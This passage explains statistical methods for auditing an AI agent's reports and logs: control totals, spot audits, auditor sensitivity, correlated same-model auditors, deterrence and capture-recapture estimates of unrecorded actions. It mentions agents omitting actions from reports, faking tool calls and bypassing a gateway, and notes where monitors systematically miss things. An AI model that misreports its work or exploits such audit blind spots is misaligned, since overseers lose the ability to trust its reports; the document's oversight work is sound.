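Knowing the last number doesn't help with actions that bypass the counter. In one of Theodoro's simulations, 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, and a 95% interval based on the counter contained the true total in 0.2% of trials. When every action got a number and entries went missing one at a time, the interval contained the true total in 94% of trials. Claude Code's telemetry events are also numbered, but the harness assigns the numbers, so an event the harness never logs may not leave a gap in the numbering.

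### Control totals

Accountants have long used control totals to catch missing entries. Before a clerk enters a batch of invoices, someone adds up the amounts and later compares the sum with the total in the books. For an agent, the outside total could be the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on the model provider's bill.

Let *T* be the number of tokens billed and *L* the number recorded in the agent's log, so that *D* = *T* − *L* tokens are missing from the log. If every missing model call used between *a* and *b* tokens, then between *D*/*b* and *D*/*a* calls are missing. For example, if the bill lists 1,240,000 tokens and the log lists 1,180,000, then 60,000 tokens are missing. If each missing call used between 3,000 and 20,000 tokens, the log omits between 3 and 20 calls.

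This bounds only the number of missing model calls. The number of missing actions could be higher, because one reply can request several tool calls and a script can take hundreds of actions without contacting the model again. It could be lower if some of the missing model calls led to no action. For example, the replies that SWE-agent refused and left out of its record would probably have appeared on the bill, even though none of the tool calls they requested ran.

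The number of bytes sent puts an upper limit on how much data could have left the firm unrecorded. If the network meter shows 48 MB and the log accounts for 45 MB, at most 3 MB is unexplained, and some of that will be retries and other overhead. The agent is therefore unlikely to have sent out a large customer database, though this is less certain if the data could have been compressed. It could still have leaked a bank account number, which takes up only a few bytes. A firm can also set a limit in advance, as in the system Li and colleagues built, which caps how much each agent may send.

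The most useful totals for the accounts manager are counts of particular actions. If the accounting system shows two changes to bank details made from the agent's account and the report lists none, she has found a material omission without reading either log.

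## Random spot audits

After comparing the report with both logs, the manager has a list of 175 recorded actions that the report doesn't mention. On most days nobody will have time to judge them all, so she does a spot audit of a random sample.

### What to draw the sample from

Checking a sample of the claims in an agent's report can reveal false claims but not omissions. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, an auditor looking for omitted items has to sample from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. For an agent, that source is a log the agent didn't write, such as the mail server's.

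*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes a case where sampling from the wrong list falsely reassured a user. On 17 July 2026, the user had an agent collect the bookmarks from a folder of notes into one table and delete 474 files. The user counted the deletions, opened four files that the agent had kept, and compared about eight rows of the table with their source notes. Everything matched. But the conversion had copied only the first web address from each note. Ninety notes contained more than one, so 196 addresses were missing from the 723-row table.

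Checking all 723 rows would not have revealed the missing addresses, because they had no rows. The user could instead have picked eight of the 474 deleted notes at random and looked for all their addresses in the table. If all 90 affected notes were among the 474, this sample would have had about an 82% chance of including at least one of them.

A program that compares every address is better still, and a second extraction later that night found the missing ones. The user concluded that claiming completeness requires comparing the whole list, and that sampling is useful for judging whether the new version preserves the meaning of the old. The accounts manager can likewise have a program list every unreported action, then sample from that list to judge which ones matter.

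### The chance of finding an omission

Suppose *N* actions went unreported, *D* of them are material, and the manager judges *n* at random. If she could draw the same action twice, each draw would miss with probability 1 − *D*/*N*, so the chance of finding at least one material omission would be

1 − (1 − *D*/*N*)ⁿ

In practice she won't judge the same action twice. Her sample then misses everything only if all *D* material actions are among the *N* − *n* she didn't pick. For 40 of the 175 actions, with five material, the chance of finding at least one is

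1 − (135/175 × 134/174 × 133/173 × 132/172 × 131/171) = 0.73

or 73%. With repeats allowed it would be 69%, because she would waste some of her draws. To reach 95% she would have to judge 78 actions, nearly half the list.

Rare omissions are much harder to find. If only one of the 175 actions were material, 40 checks would find it 23% of the time, and it would take 167 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. A manager who worries about a single unreported payment would do better to search for payments than to sample actions at random.

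When the list is long, its length hardly matters. If a share *r* of the actions is material, the number of checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*)

rounded up. This gives 59 checks at a rate of 5% and 299 at a rate of 1%.

These numbers apply when the manager draws each action separately from the whole list. If she picks six shifts and checks ten actions in each, she learns less, because omissions probably cluster in certain shifts. With a correlation of 0.2 between actions in the same shift, her 60 checks provide about as much information as 21 separate draws.

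Spot audits are better at catching habitual omissions than isolated ones. If every shift looked like this one, three daily audits of 40 actions would find at least one material omission 98% of the time. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) uses this kind of calculation for a registry that AI agents consult before they contact each other. In one test, a compromised registry corrupted 30% of requests, and three effective checks ran every 15 seconds. The paper's formula gives an average of about 23 seconds to the first detection, assuming the registry can't distinguish the checks from ordinary requests. The manager should likewise keep her audit schedule private so that the agent can't predict which actions will be checked.

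### From a sample to a total

A spot audit can find no omissions even when some exist. If *n* random checks are all clean, the highest omission rate *r* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *r*, this gives *nr* ≈ 3, so the rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

For 40 clean checks, the upper bound is 3/40, or 7.5%, which is about 13 of the 175 actions. An exact calculation for a list this short gives 11. This is weak reassurance, because a random sample of 40 would miss all five material actions 27% of the time. Vets have the same problem when they certify that a herd is free of disease. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test.

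If the manager finds *k* material actions in the sample, she can scale up to estimate a total of *Nk*/*n*. Finding one in a sample of 40 gives an estimate of 4.4, which is close to the truth, but the exact 95% interval runs from 1 to 20.

The method works better for common events. Suppose that 12 of the 40 were repeats of a call that had already failed. With *p* = 12/40, the estimated total is 175 × 0.3, or about 53, and its standard error is

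*N* × √[(1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* − 1)] = 11.3

The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of about 30 to 75. The factor 1 − *n*/*N* shrinks the standard error because the auditor has already seen part of the list.

Sometimes the manager can't judge an entry she drew, for example because the harness didn't save the result. Replacing it with another entry would bias the estimate if actions with missing results are more likely to be serious. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor considers whether the conclusion would change if all the unexamined items were wrong and, if so, looks for other evidence.

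### Drawing risky actions more often

Simple random sampling is as likely to select an inbox search as a change of bank details. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors must instead examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and they may divide the rest into similar groups and sample from each.

Suppose 25 of the 175 unreported actions are changes, deletions or messages and the other 150 are searches and look-ups. The manager could use her 40 checks on 20 actions from each group. All five material actions are in the smaller group, so she would miss them all only if they were the five actions in that group she didn't check, a chance of 1 in 53,130.

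She then has to correct for the unequal chances of selection by counting each material action in the sample as 1 divided by its probability of being selected. An action in the risky group had a 20/25 chance, so it counts as 1.25, and one in the routine group had a 20/150 chance, so it counts as 7.5. If she finds four material actions in the risky group and none in the routine group, the estimated total is 4 × 1.25 = 5. If she ignored the weights and applied the sample rate of 4 in 40 to all 175 actions, she would get 17.5.

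Every action needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that the auditor never samples. The routine group may include material actions, such as opening the payroll folder. If the auditor checks 20 routine actions and finds no material ones, the group could still contain up to 19 of them at 95% confidence.

### Auditors who miss things

Auditors don't recognise every material omission they draw. According to the PCAOB standard, even auditors who examine every document can overlook an error. If an auditor recognises a share *s* of the material omissions she draws (her sensitivity), each check succeeds with probability *rs*, instead of the *r* used so far, which assumes she recognises all of them.

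| Share of actions that are material | Checks needed if the auditor misses nothing | Checks needed at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

For the accounts agent, the chance that 40 checks find a material omission falls from 73% to 52%. The estimated total also needs correcting, so finding one material omission in 40 checks now suggests a total of about seven (4.4/0.6).

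A 60% detection rate is realistic for some model auditors. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), two models audited the records of financial agents and found between 58% and 70% of the defects. What else the auditor reads can affect detection even more. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), one auditing model scored 40.2% on omissions in the work of GPT-4.1 Mini, but 0.7% when the record also contained a wrong suggestion. The auditor should therefore judge each entry before it sees anyone else's account of the problem, including the agent's.

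An auditor who wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions will raise about two false alarms in 99 checks, so one flag doesn't establish that anything is wrong. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method for animal tests that allows a set number of positive results before rejecting the claim that disease is rare. The manager can more easily check each flag by rereading the log entry behind it.

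### Auditors built on the same model

The cheapest auditor is often another copy of the agent's own model. If the agent left a change of bank details out of its report because it judged the change unimportant, a copy reading the log may well make the same judgment. The auditor would then be worst at finding the kinds of omissions the agent makes.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe this mathematically. If two reviewers each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is

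*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two auditors each miss 40% of omissions, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 16%. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine model judges from seven families provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, the two auditors would both miss 27% of omissions.

Adding more copies may not help either, because some omissions may be invisible to every auditor built on a given model. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a case where a single auditor misses 10% of faults and shares nine tenths of its misses with the agent. However many such auditors the firm adds, at least 9% of faults escape. They also calculate that an internal team using a same-family auditor would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Both results depend on assumed values, and the second ranges from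 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible assumptions.

Direct measurements of whether models audit their own records leniently are less alarming but also less informative. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, DeepSeek V4 Pro found 70.0% of defects in its own records and 66.7% in GLM-5's, while GLM-5 found 58.3% in both, so neither model found a smaller share in its own records. But the test could detect only gaps of about 17 percentage points or more, and with just two models it couldn't separate leniency from differences in how hard each model's records were to audit.

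Some evidence supports mixing vendors. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude had both written and audited a system's instructions. When models from OpenAI, Google and xAI searched a test version with planted defects, each missed different defects, but together they found them all. The test was small, and the nine-judge result suggests that models from different vendors often miss the same things. Still, a manager who can afford two model auditors should choose them from different vendors. She should also measure their sensitivity on omissions that people have found in the agent's real reports, since planted defects may be easier to find.

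### When misreporting stops paying

Audits might also discourage omissions. Suppose that whoever benefits from a misleading report gains *g* if nobody notices and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected gain is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. Misreporting is unprofitable when this is negative, which means

*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives the same condition with an extra term for the cost of writing each kind of report.

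If the manager audits a share *a* of reports in full and her auditor has sensitivity *s*, the probability of catching a misreport is *p* = *as*. With a penalty of four times the gain, *p* must exceed 20% to deter misreporting, so an auditor with 60% sensitivity has to check more than a third of reports. With a penalty of half the gain, *p* must exceed 67%, so misreporting would still benefit the agent on average even if that auditor checked every report.

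The required penalty also depends on how much the report leaves out. If there are five omissions, 40 checks have a 52% chance of exposing at least one, and a penalty slightly below the gain is enough. If there is only one omission, the chance falls to 14%, and the penalty must be more than six times the gain.

Bańka and Chudziak tested audits on pairs of GPT-4.1 agents, in which a trader proposed deals and a risk manager approved or rejected them. Fewer than 1% of approved deals broke the rules, with similar results whether each audit checked one randomly chosen claim or all four. Bad approvals were just as rare without audits, so the test can't show that audits deter, although they interpret the results as strong deterrence. In the test with the greatest temptation, the gain was 2, the penalty 1 and the audit rate 30%. By their own condition, deterrence required a chance of exposure above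 about 67%, yet only 0.4% of approvals were bad, so the agents evidently had some other reason to follow the rules.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, April 2026) considers how best to distribute audits. Its "agents" are people, such as benefit claimants who may misstate their assets. Each claimant reports a category, an official audits a set share of the reports in each category, and an audit always exposes a false report. In one example, a low-category claimant receives 1 for an honest report and 2 for a false claim to the higher category, with a penalty of 4 if caught. If the official audits a share *p* of higher-category reports, lying pays 2 − 4*p* on average, which is less than honesty pays once *p* exceeds 25%. Raising the audit rate from just below 25% to just above it switches every low-category claimant from lying to honest reporting and raises the official's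 payoff from about 0.25 to nearly 1.9.

The main result is a fast method for finding audit rates as close to the best possible as desired, even if claimants respond in the way that is worst for the official. The best policy sometimes tolerates lying by claimants in the lowest categories because auditing them would cost more than it saves. Changing the rates after seeing the reports brings no advantage over committing to them in advance, provided that no single claimant can shift the overall pattern of reports and that penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate needed for the same effect.

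The manager can therefore announce her audit rates as long as she keeps secret which reports she will audit. By analogy, she should also audit reports that claim a full review more often than reports that admit gaps. However, Das and colleagues leave open the case where audits sometimes miss a false report, which is the usual situation with agents.

### Whether a penalty means anything to a model

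The case for spot audits as a deterrent assumes that the audited party cares about the penalty. A deployed model has no money to lose, and its weights usually stay the same whatever an auditor finds. In its next session, it won't know that it failed an audit unless someone puts that in its instructions. A model might still write fuller reports if it is told about audits, but that would be a habit from training, and whoever manages the model would have to test for it.

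Developers can penalize omissions found in an audit by lowering the model's score during training. A 10% chance of losing ten points lowers the average score as much as a certain loss of one point, so in principle random audits push the model in the same direction as checking every report, but with more noise. They would also correct the scores from a grader that sees only the final message.

This reply follows from how training works, but *p* is zero for any kind of omission the auditor always overlooks, and training could teach the model to make more of those. This risk is especially high if the auditor is built on the same model. The audit also has to use records the model can't write, because training may otherwise reward false log entries like the faked tool calls in the incident METR investigated.

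The second reply is that the people who build or run the agent can be penalized. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something similar for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on that piece and any release that depends on it would stop until they fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything. The paper cites experimental evidence that people check automated work more carefully when they feel accountable for it.

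Their proposal tests people's understanding, not agents' reports, but a firm could easily adapt the penalty. For example, a failed spot audit could suspend the accounts agent's permission to change bank details until its vendor had dealt with the cause. This would give the vendor a reason to make the reports more complete. Without such an arrangement, spot audits will probably find omissions but not deter them.

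### Audits triggered by warning signs

A program can check for warning signs and send only suspicious actions to an auditor, instead of choosing actions at random. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured how much this saves. Their rules flag risky single actions and sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending data out. A language model audits the flagged actions before they run. The same model improved the rules and the audit instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed harm and false alarms. The final test had 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs of workplace tasks.

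| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The improved rules cut token use by 69% and still detected most of the unsafe runs. But Zhang and colleagues counted a run as detected whenever the model provider refused to process the audit, and 14 of the 59 detections with the improved rules rest only on such refusals. If refusals don't count, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6% with the improved rules and 64.2% when every action is audited.

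Random audits were not tested, but they can be roughly compared with the improved rules, which audited about 29% of actions. If each unsafe run contained one telltale action, auditing 29% of actions at random would detect about 23% of unsafe runs. The improved rules detected 72.8%, so random audits are a poor substitute for good rules when the warning signs are known.

Random audits can check actions that the rules don't select. In five of the ten unsafe runs that only full auditing detected, the rules had skipped the decisive action. The skipped actions were a software upgrade, a call made through Python, two browser clicks and a final report. A rule that never selects final reports will never catch a misleading one. Because a random audit gives every action some chance of selection, it can also be used to estimate how much the rules miss.

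The two methods work well together. Auditing a random tenth of the actions that the rules skip would add about 0.6 audits per run and bring the total to roughly 18,000 tokens, well under half the tokens needed to audit everything. Each problem found in the random sample would count as ten in the estimate.

Checking everything can use fewer resources than sampling if a program can do it without a model or a person. In the tests by Laws and colleagues, the registry kept about 85% of its normal throughput under random auditing and 95% under continuous monitoring, probably because the registry had to answer each audit request, while the monitor mostly read logs. The accounts manager could have a program list every change of bank details, deletion and outside message for her to read, and use her remaining time to check a few randomly chosen searches and look-ups.

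## Estimating unrecorded actions from overlapping logs

Reconciliation and spot audits can't reach the five actions that are missing from both logs, but capture-recapture can estimate how many there are.

### The two-list estimate

Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, explain the method with animals. A biologist catches *n*₁ animals, tags them and lets them go. Later she catches *n*₂ animals and finds that *m* of them have tags. The tagged share of the second catch, *m*/*n*₂, should be close to the tagged share of the whole population, *n*₁/*N*. Setting the two equal gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

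*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For the accounts manager, an entry in the agent's log works like a tag. The gateway's log has 150 actions, and 135 of them (90%) are also in the agent's log. If the agent's log caught 90% of all actions, its 180 entries imply a total of 180/0.9, or 200. She has seen 195 of these in at least one log, so about five are in neither. She can also get this number directly by multiplying the 45 actions that only the agent's log has by the 15 that only the gateway has, and dividing by the 135 matches:

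45 × 15 / 135 = 5

The formula is biased in small samples and breaks down if nothing matches. Chapman's version corrects for this by adding one to each count:

(181 × 151) / 136 − 1 = 199.96

The usual variance for this estimate, which Theodoro takes from a textbook by Seber, is

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)]

The variance here is 7.3, so the standard error is 2.7 and the 95% interval runs from 194.7 to 205.3. The lower end is impossible, because the manager has already seen 195 actions. A profile-likelihood interval avoids this problem by including only whole numbers from 195 upwards that, taken as the true total, would make the observed counts reasonably likely. This gives 196 to 205, so between one and ten actions are missing from both logs.

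The interval is narrow because the overlap is large. If the manager looked at a single hour in which the logs had 9 and 8 entries, the estimate would be 12 with six matches and 14.4 with five. She should therefore estimate totals for whole shifts or weeks.

### Births, software faults and event logs

Demographers used the same arithmetic to check official registers. In *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates*, Sekar and Deming (1949) proposed comparing two sources that each miss some events. The All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health gives the example of a registration system and a sample survey. Counting the births that appear in both makes it possible to estimate how many appear in neither.

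In 1992, Eick and colleagues brought the method to software inspection, in which several people read the same document and list the faults they find. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026), Eick's team applied it to 13 reviews whose true number of faults was unknown. Later researchers put 15 to 29 known faults back into each of several documents to check the estimates.

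Capture-recapture has had mixed results in software inspections. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, concluded that real inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, which makes the estimates too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reviewed the field and found many evaluations of the method but too little experience of using it in practice. A firm with two logs is in much the same position as a team with two inspectors, although there is less to estimate if each log records most actions.

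Researchers in process mining, who reconstruct how an organisation works from its event logs, ask a slightly different question. They want to know how many kinds of behaviour a log has yet to show. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) divides the number of kinds observed by an estimated total. The estimate, called Chao1, depends on how many kinds appeared only once or twice. If the accounts agent's log shows 12 kinds of call, four of them once and two of them twice, the estimated total is

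12 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 16

and the log is 75% complete in this sense. A small log may happen to contain no kind that appears exactly once, in which case the formula wrongly gives 100%. Even a correct 100% would not mean that every action has an entry. A log that shows one change of bank details has shown that kind of action, whether there was one such change or ten.

### How each assumption can fail

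The two-list estimate makes four assumptions. The population is closed, so both logs cover the same actions over the same period. Linkage is exact, so the manager recognises every true match and makes no false ones. The logs are independent, so an action's presence in one doesn't change its chance of being in the other. Every action had some chance of appearing in each log.

The table shows what happens to the estimate when something goes wrong. The first row is the original example.

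| What goes wrong | Agent's log | Gateway's log | Matches | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 150 | 135 | 200 | 200 |
| An outage stops both logs for 40 actions | 144 | 120 | 108 | 160 | 200 |
| Changes are easier to record than searches, in both logs | 140 | 140 | 106 | 185 | 200 |
| The logs tend to record different actions | 180 | 150 | 130 | 208 | 200 |
| The manager misses 9 true matches | 180 | 150 | 126 | 214 | 200 |
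| The manager makes 9 false matches | 180 | 150 | 144 | 188 | 200 |
| The agent's log has 20 entries for calls that never ran | 200 | 150 | 135 | 222 | 200 |
| The gateway's log includes 10 actions from the next shift | 180 | 160 | 135 | 213 | 200 |
| Another 20 actions could not appear in either log | 180 | 150 | 135 | 200 | 220 |

The shared outage is the most worrying case because the logs agree well on the actions they did record. The manager would conclude that about four actions are missing from both logs, when the true number is 44. Chapman's interval would run from about 155 to 165 and give her no sign of the error.

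Dependence can also arise without an outage. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) mentions death certificates and hospital records, which are both more likely to include severe cases of cancer. Mild cases tend to be missing from both, so the estimate is too low. The third row of the table shows the same effect with 100 changes and 100 searches, where each log records 90% of the changes and 50% of the searches. If the manager estimates the two groups separately, she gets the correct totals of 90 × 90 / 81 = 100 changes and 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 searches. She should always do this when she knows some kinds of action are harder to record.

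The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, occurs when the two lists tend to pick up different things. Sun and colleagues give the example of clinics that serve separate areas. In an earlier project by Takamatsu and colleagues, one program found citations by label and another by name. Authors normally use one or the other, so there was little overlap and the estimate was too high. In the table, the two logs together hold all 200 actions, but the estimated number missing is about eight.

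The fourth assumption is stricter than it needs to be, because only one of the logs must have the same chance of recording every action. Suppose 40 of the 200 actions run on the agent's own machine and can never reach the gateway. The gateway's log then has 120 entries, of which 108 match the agent's 180, and the estimate is still 180 × 120 / 108 = 200. The estimate is still correct because the agent's log records 90% of every kind of action, whether or not the gateway recorded it. Few real logs are that uniform, but the manager is more likely to find one such log than two.

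### False entries and bad matches

Missed matches cause two errors. In the table, the manager counts nine actions twice and concludes that she has seen 204. The smaller overlap also makes both logs look less complete than they are, so she estimates that ten actions are missing from both logs instead of five. False matches have the reverse effect. Berenberg and Bagrow had to deal with this problem before comparing three lists of causes and effects, because people had described the same cause in different words.

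If the manager can't match entries, she might try the method in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017), which needs only each log's total for many separate shifts. The totals rise and fall together because both depend on how many actions the agent took, so she can use their covariance in place of the number of matches. But the method assumes that the number of actions varies from shift to shift only by chance, following a Poisson distribution. A busy month-end would increase the covariance and make the estimate too low. Even if the assumption held, the standard error after 100 shifts like this one would be about 32 actions, far too large to detect five.

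Log entries for actions that never happened also inflate the estimate. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They ran a text search for places where one file used a result from another, and the compiled files gave the true count, 74,660 in the sample. Only 81.8% of the search's hits were real. With the hits as one list and the true uses as the other, the estimate was 1/0.818, or 1.22, times the true count, which they point out follows from the arithmetic. Likewise, if a tenth of the agent's log entries describe calls that never ran, the estimate rises from 200 to 200/0.9, or about 222.

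The 95% interval in the proof study ran from 90,654 to 91,930, far from the true value. This kind of interval accounts only for chance. More data makes it narrower but doesn't correct errors caused by false entries or by logs that fail together.

### Adding a third log

Suppose the firm also collects the logs of the mail server and the accounting system and combines them into one list, the services' log, which holds 120 of the 200 actions. Each action now has one of eight possible histories, and the manager can count the actions for seven of them.

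| | In the services' log | Not in the services' log |
|---|---|---|
| In both the agent's and the gateway's logs | 81 | 54 |
| In the agent's log only | 27 | 18 |
| In the gateway's log only | 9 | 6 |
| In neither | 3 | ? |

The third log immediately helps by revealing three of the five actions that were missing from the other two. It also lets the manager allow for some dependence between logs, which she can do with a log-linear model. For each history, let *a*, *g* and *s* be 1 if the action is in the agent's, gateway's or services' log and 0 if it isn't. The model gives the expected count μ as

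log μ = β₀ + β₁*a* + β₂*g* + β₃*s* + β₄*ag* + β₅*as* + β₆*gs* + β₇*ags*

The coefficients β₁ to β₃ reflect how much each log records. Coefficients β₄ to β₆ are pairwise interactions. For example, β₄ is positive if the agent's and gateway's logs tend to hold the same actions. The three-way interaction is β₇.

There are eight coefficients but only seven counts, so the manager has to fix one of them by assumption. The usual choice is to set β₇ to zero. The missing number is then

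(81 × 18 × 6 × 3) / (54 × 27 × 9) = 2

which is correct. With only two logs there are four coefficients and three counts, so the interaction that has to go is the one between the two logs. Setting it to zero is the same as assuming that they are independent.

She can also use what she knows about the logs to choose a simpler model. Theodoro, who has tested the method on agent logs with mixed results, mainly uses one that allows two logs to fail together but assumes that a third record, the end state, misses actions independently of them. This amounts to merging the first two logs into one list. In the outage example, the two logs together hold 156 actions. If a third record holds half of all actions, including half of those in the outage, it has 100 entries, of which 78 match. The estimate is

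156 × 100 / 78 = 200

instead of the 160 that the first two logs gave. The third record needs to be of a different kind for this to work. A third log that went down in the same outage would add almost nothing.

### The assumption that the data cannot test

Setting β₇ to zero assumes that the odds ratio between the agent's log and the gateway's log is the same whether or not an action is in the services' log. Among actions in the services' log, the odds that an action is in the agent's log are 81 to 9 if it is in the gateway's log and 27 to 3 if it isn't. Both equal 9, so the odds ratio is 1. Among actions that aren't in the services' log, the odds are 54 to 6 for those in the gateway's log, so under the assumption they must be 18 to 2 for those absent from it.

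But nobody has counted the 2. If the real number were 20, the odds ratio outside the services' log would be 10, and the seven counts would not change. The model fits the counts perfectly in either case, so no test of fit can distinguish the two cases. Stephen Fienberg wrote of the model's assumption in 1972, "We have no way of checking this assumption."

In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show how much an estimate can depend on the identifying assumption. They used four lists containing 4,400 civilians killed in the 1999 Kosovo war. If there is no four-way interaction among the lists, the estimated total is 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval from 5,304 to 28,579. If the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists are independent, the estimate is 9,691, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308.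 They prefer the second assumption because both groups interviewed refugees in similar regions and neither tried to avoid or seek out the other's witnesses. They say nobody should produce an estimate when no assumption can be justified.

Many analysts instead fit a range of models and choose the one that best matches the observed counts. *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (2023) warns that they often don't realize how inadequate this is. Fit can help analysts decide which pairwise interactions to keep, but it can't show whether the unrecorded actions follow the same pattern as the recorded ones.

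More logs don't remove the problem either. With four, the assumption is about ratios of odds ratios, and it's hard to judge whether it is plausible for a mail server and a harness. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) adds that standard log-linear models can't account for actions having different chances of being recorded. Each added log also doubles the number of possible histories, so some soon have few actions or none. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (You, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) points out that the formula is undefined if any history has no actions.

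One small count can greatly change the estimate. Sun and colleagues illustrate their notation with three samples from a population of 100. Together the samples miss 49 members, and only one member is in all three. The formula that assumes no three-way interaction gives 74 missing members, but it would have given 148 if one more member had appeared in all three samples. Two or three good logs are better than six whose relationships nobody understands, provided the manager can defend the assumption about them from how the firm built them.

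### Bounds on the missing actions

Because some actions are harder to record than others, the simple estimate is often too low. Theodoro cites a 1987 paper by Anne Chao on this problem. Chao's lower bound uses only the number of actions in exactly one log, *f*₁, and in exactly two, *f*₂. With *K* equally good logs, the number missing from all of them is at least

[(*K* − 1) / *K*] × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

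on average. In the example with changes and searches, 68 actions are in one log and 106 in both, so the bound is ½ × 68² / 212, or about 11. The true number is 26. The bound is correct but not very close.

The estimate is a lower bound only if the logs have similar chances of recording each action and don't fail together. In the original example, 60 actions are in one log and 135 are in both, which gives an estimate of 6.7 unrecorded actions. The true number is five. The estimate is too high because the agent's log records 90% of actions and the gateway's only 75%. It can also be too high if the logs tend to record different actions. A manager who doesn't want to rely on these assumptions can use the 195 actions she has seen as a minimum for the total, provided that she has matched them correctly and none of the entries is false.

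Sun and colleagues let the analyst choose a range for the odds ratio between two logs instead of assuming that it is exactly 1. In the original example, an odds ratio of θ means that 5θ actions are missing from both logs. If the manager believes θ is between 0.5 and 3, the number missing is between 2.5 and 15, and the total is between about 198 and 210. Sun and colleagues then widen such a range to allow for chance.

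The range is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing it. The shared outage corresponds to an odds ratio of 11, so an upper limit of 3 would have given at most 168 actions, well short of 200. In the Kosovo data, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues found that slight dependence made little difference to the estimate, which rose from 9,691 to 10,534 when the odds ratio increased from 1 to about 1.1. At about 1.4, the estimate was 12,942, and its interval barely overlapped with the original one. They considered positive dependence plausible because Human Rights Watch chose where to interview partly based on reports of abuses.

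The manager can get some idea of the range by looking at what the agent's logs share. Two logs that pass through the same relay could easily have an odds ratio above 10. A range close to 1 is easier to defend for logs that run on separate machines with separate storage, although a network failure could still affect both.

### Planting known actions

Gadrich and Katriel note that one can't determine both the true number and the detection rate from a single imperfect count. The agent's 180 log entries could come from 200 actions recorded at 90%, or from 360 recorded at 50%. If the manager knows the rate, she can estimate the true number from one log by dividing its count by the rate.

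She can measure the log's recording rate by seeding, or planting actions she knows about and checking how many the log records. She might send the agent invoices from invented suppliers, each of which should lead to a known entry in a test account. If the log records 36 of 40 planted actions, its rate is about 90%, and its 180 entries for real work imply about 200 real actions. With only 40 planted actions, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%, so the total could be between 187 and 234. If she plants 400 actions and the log records 360, the range shrinks to about 194 to 208.

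Seeding also lets the manager check the independence assumption. She knows every planted action, so she can count those that neither log recorded and fill in the missing cell of the table for them. If one log records 90% of the 400 planted actions and the other records 75%, about 10 should be missing from both if the logs are independent. If she finds 30 missing from both, the logs tend to miss the same actions, and the ordinary estimate for real work is probably too low.

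This only works if the planted actions resemble the real ones. A test invoice that arrives at noon won't expose an outage that happens every night. If the test invoices never give the agent a reason to use a browser, they won't show how often it uses one to get around the gateway. The manager should spread the tests over different hours and kinds of action, and make sure that the agent performs them itself, because calls she makes by hand test the gateway but not the harness.

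### Why the agent's report makes a poor list

The agent's own report is another list of actions, and it costs nothing to obtain. But the 20 actions it covers are all in the agent's log, so combining those two lists gives an estimate of

20 × 180 / 20 = 180

and suggests that the log is complete. All 20 are also in the gateway's log, so that combination gives 150, although the manager has already seen 195 actions. The report names finished invoices and emails, which both logs record reliably. It leaves out odd or failed calls, which are probably the ones most likely to be missing from the logs too.

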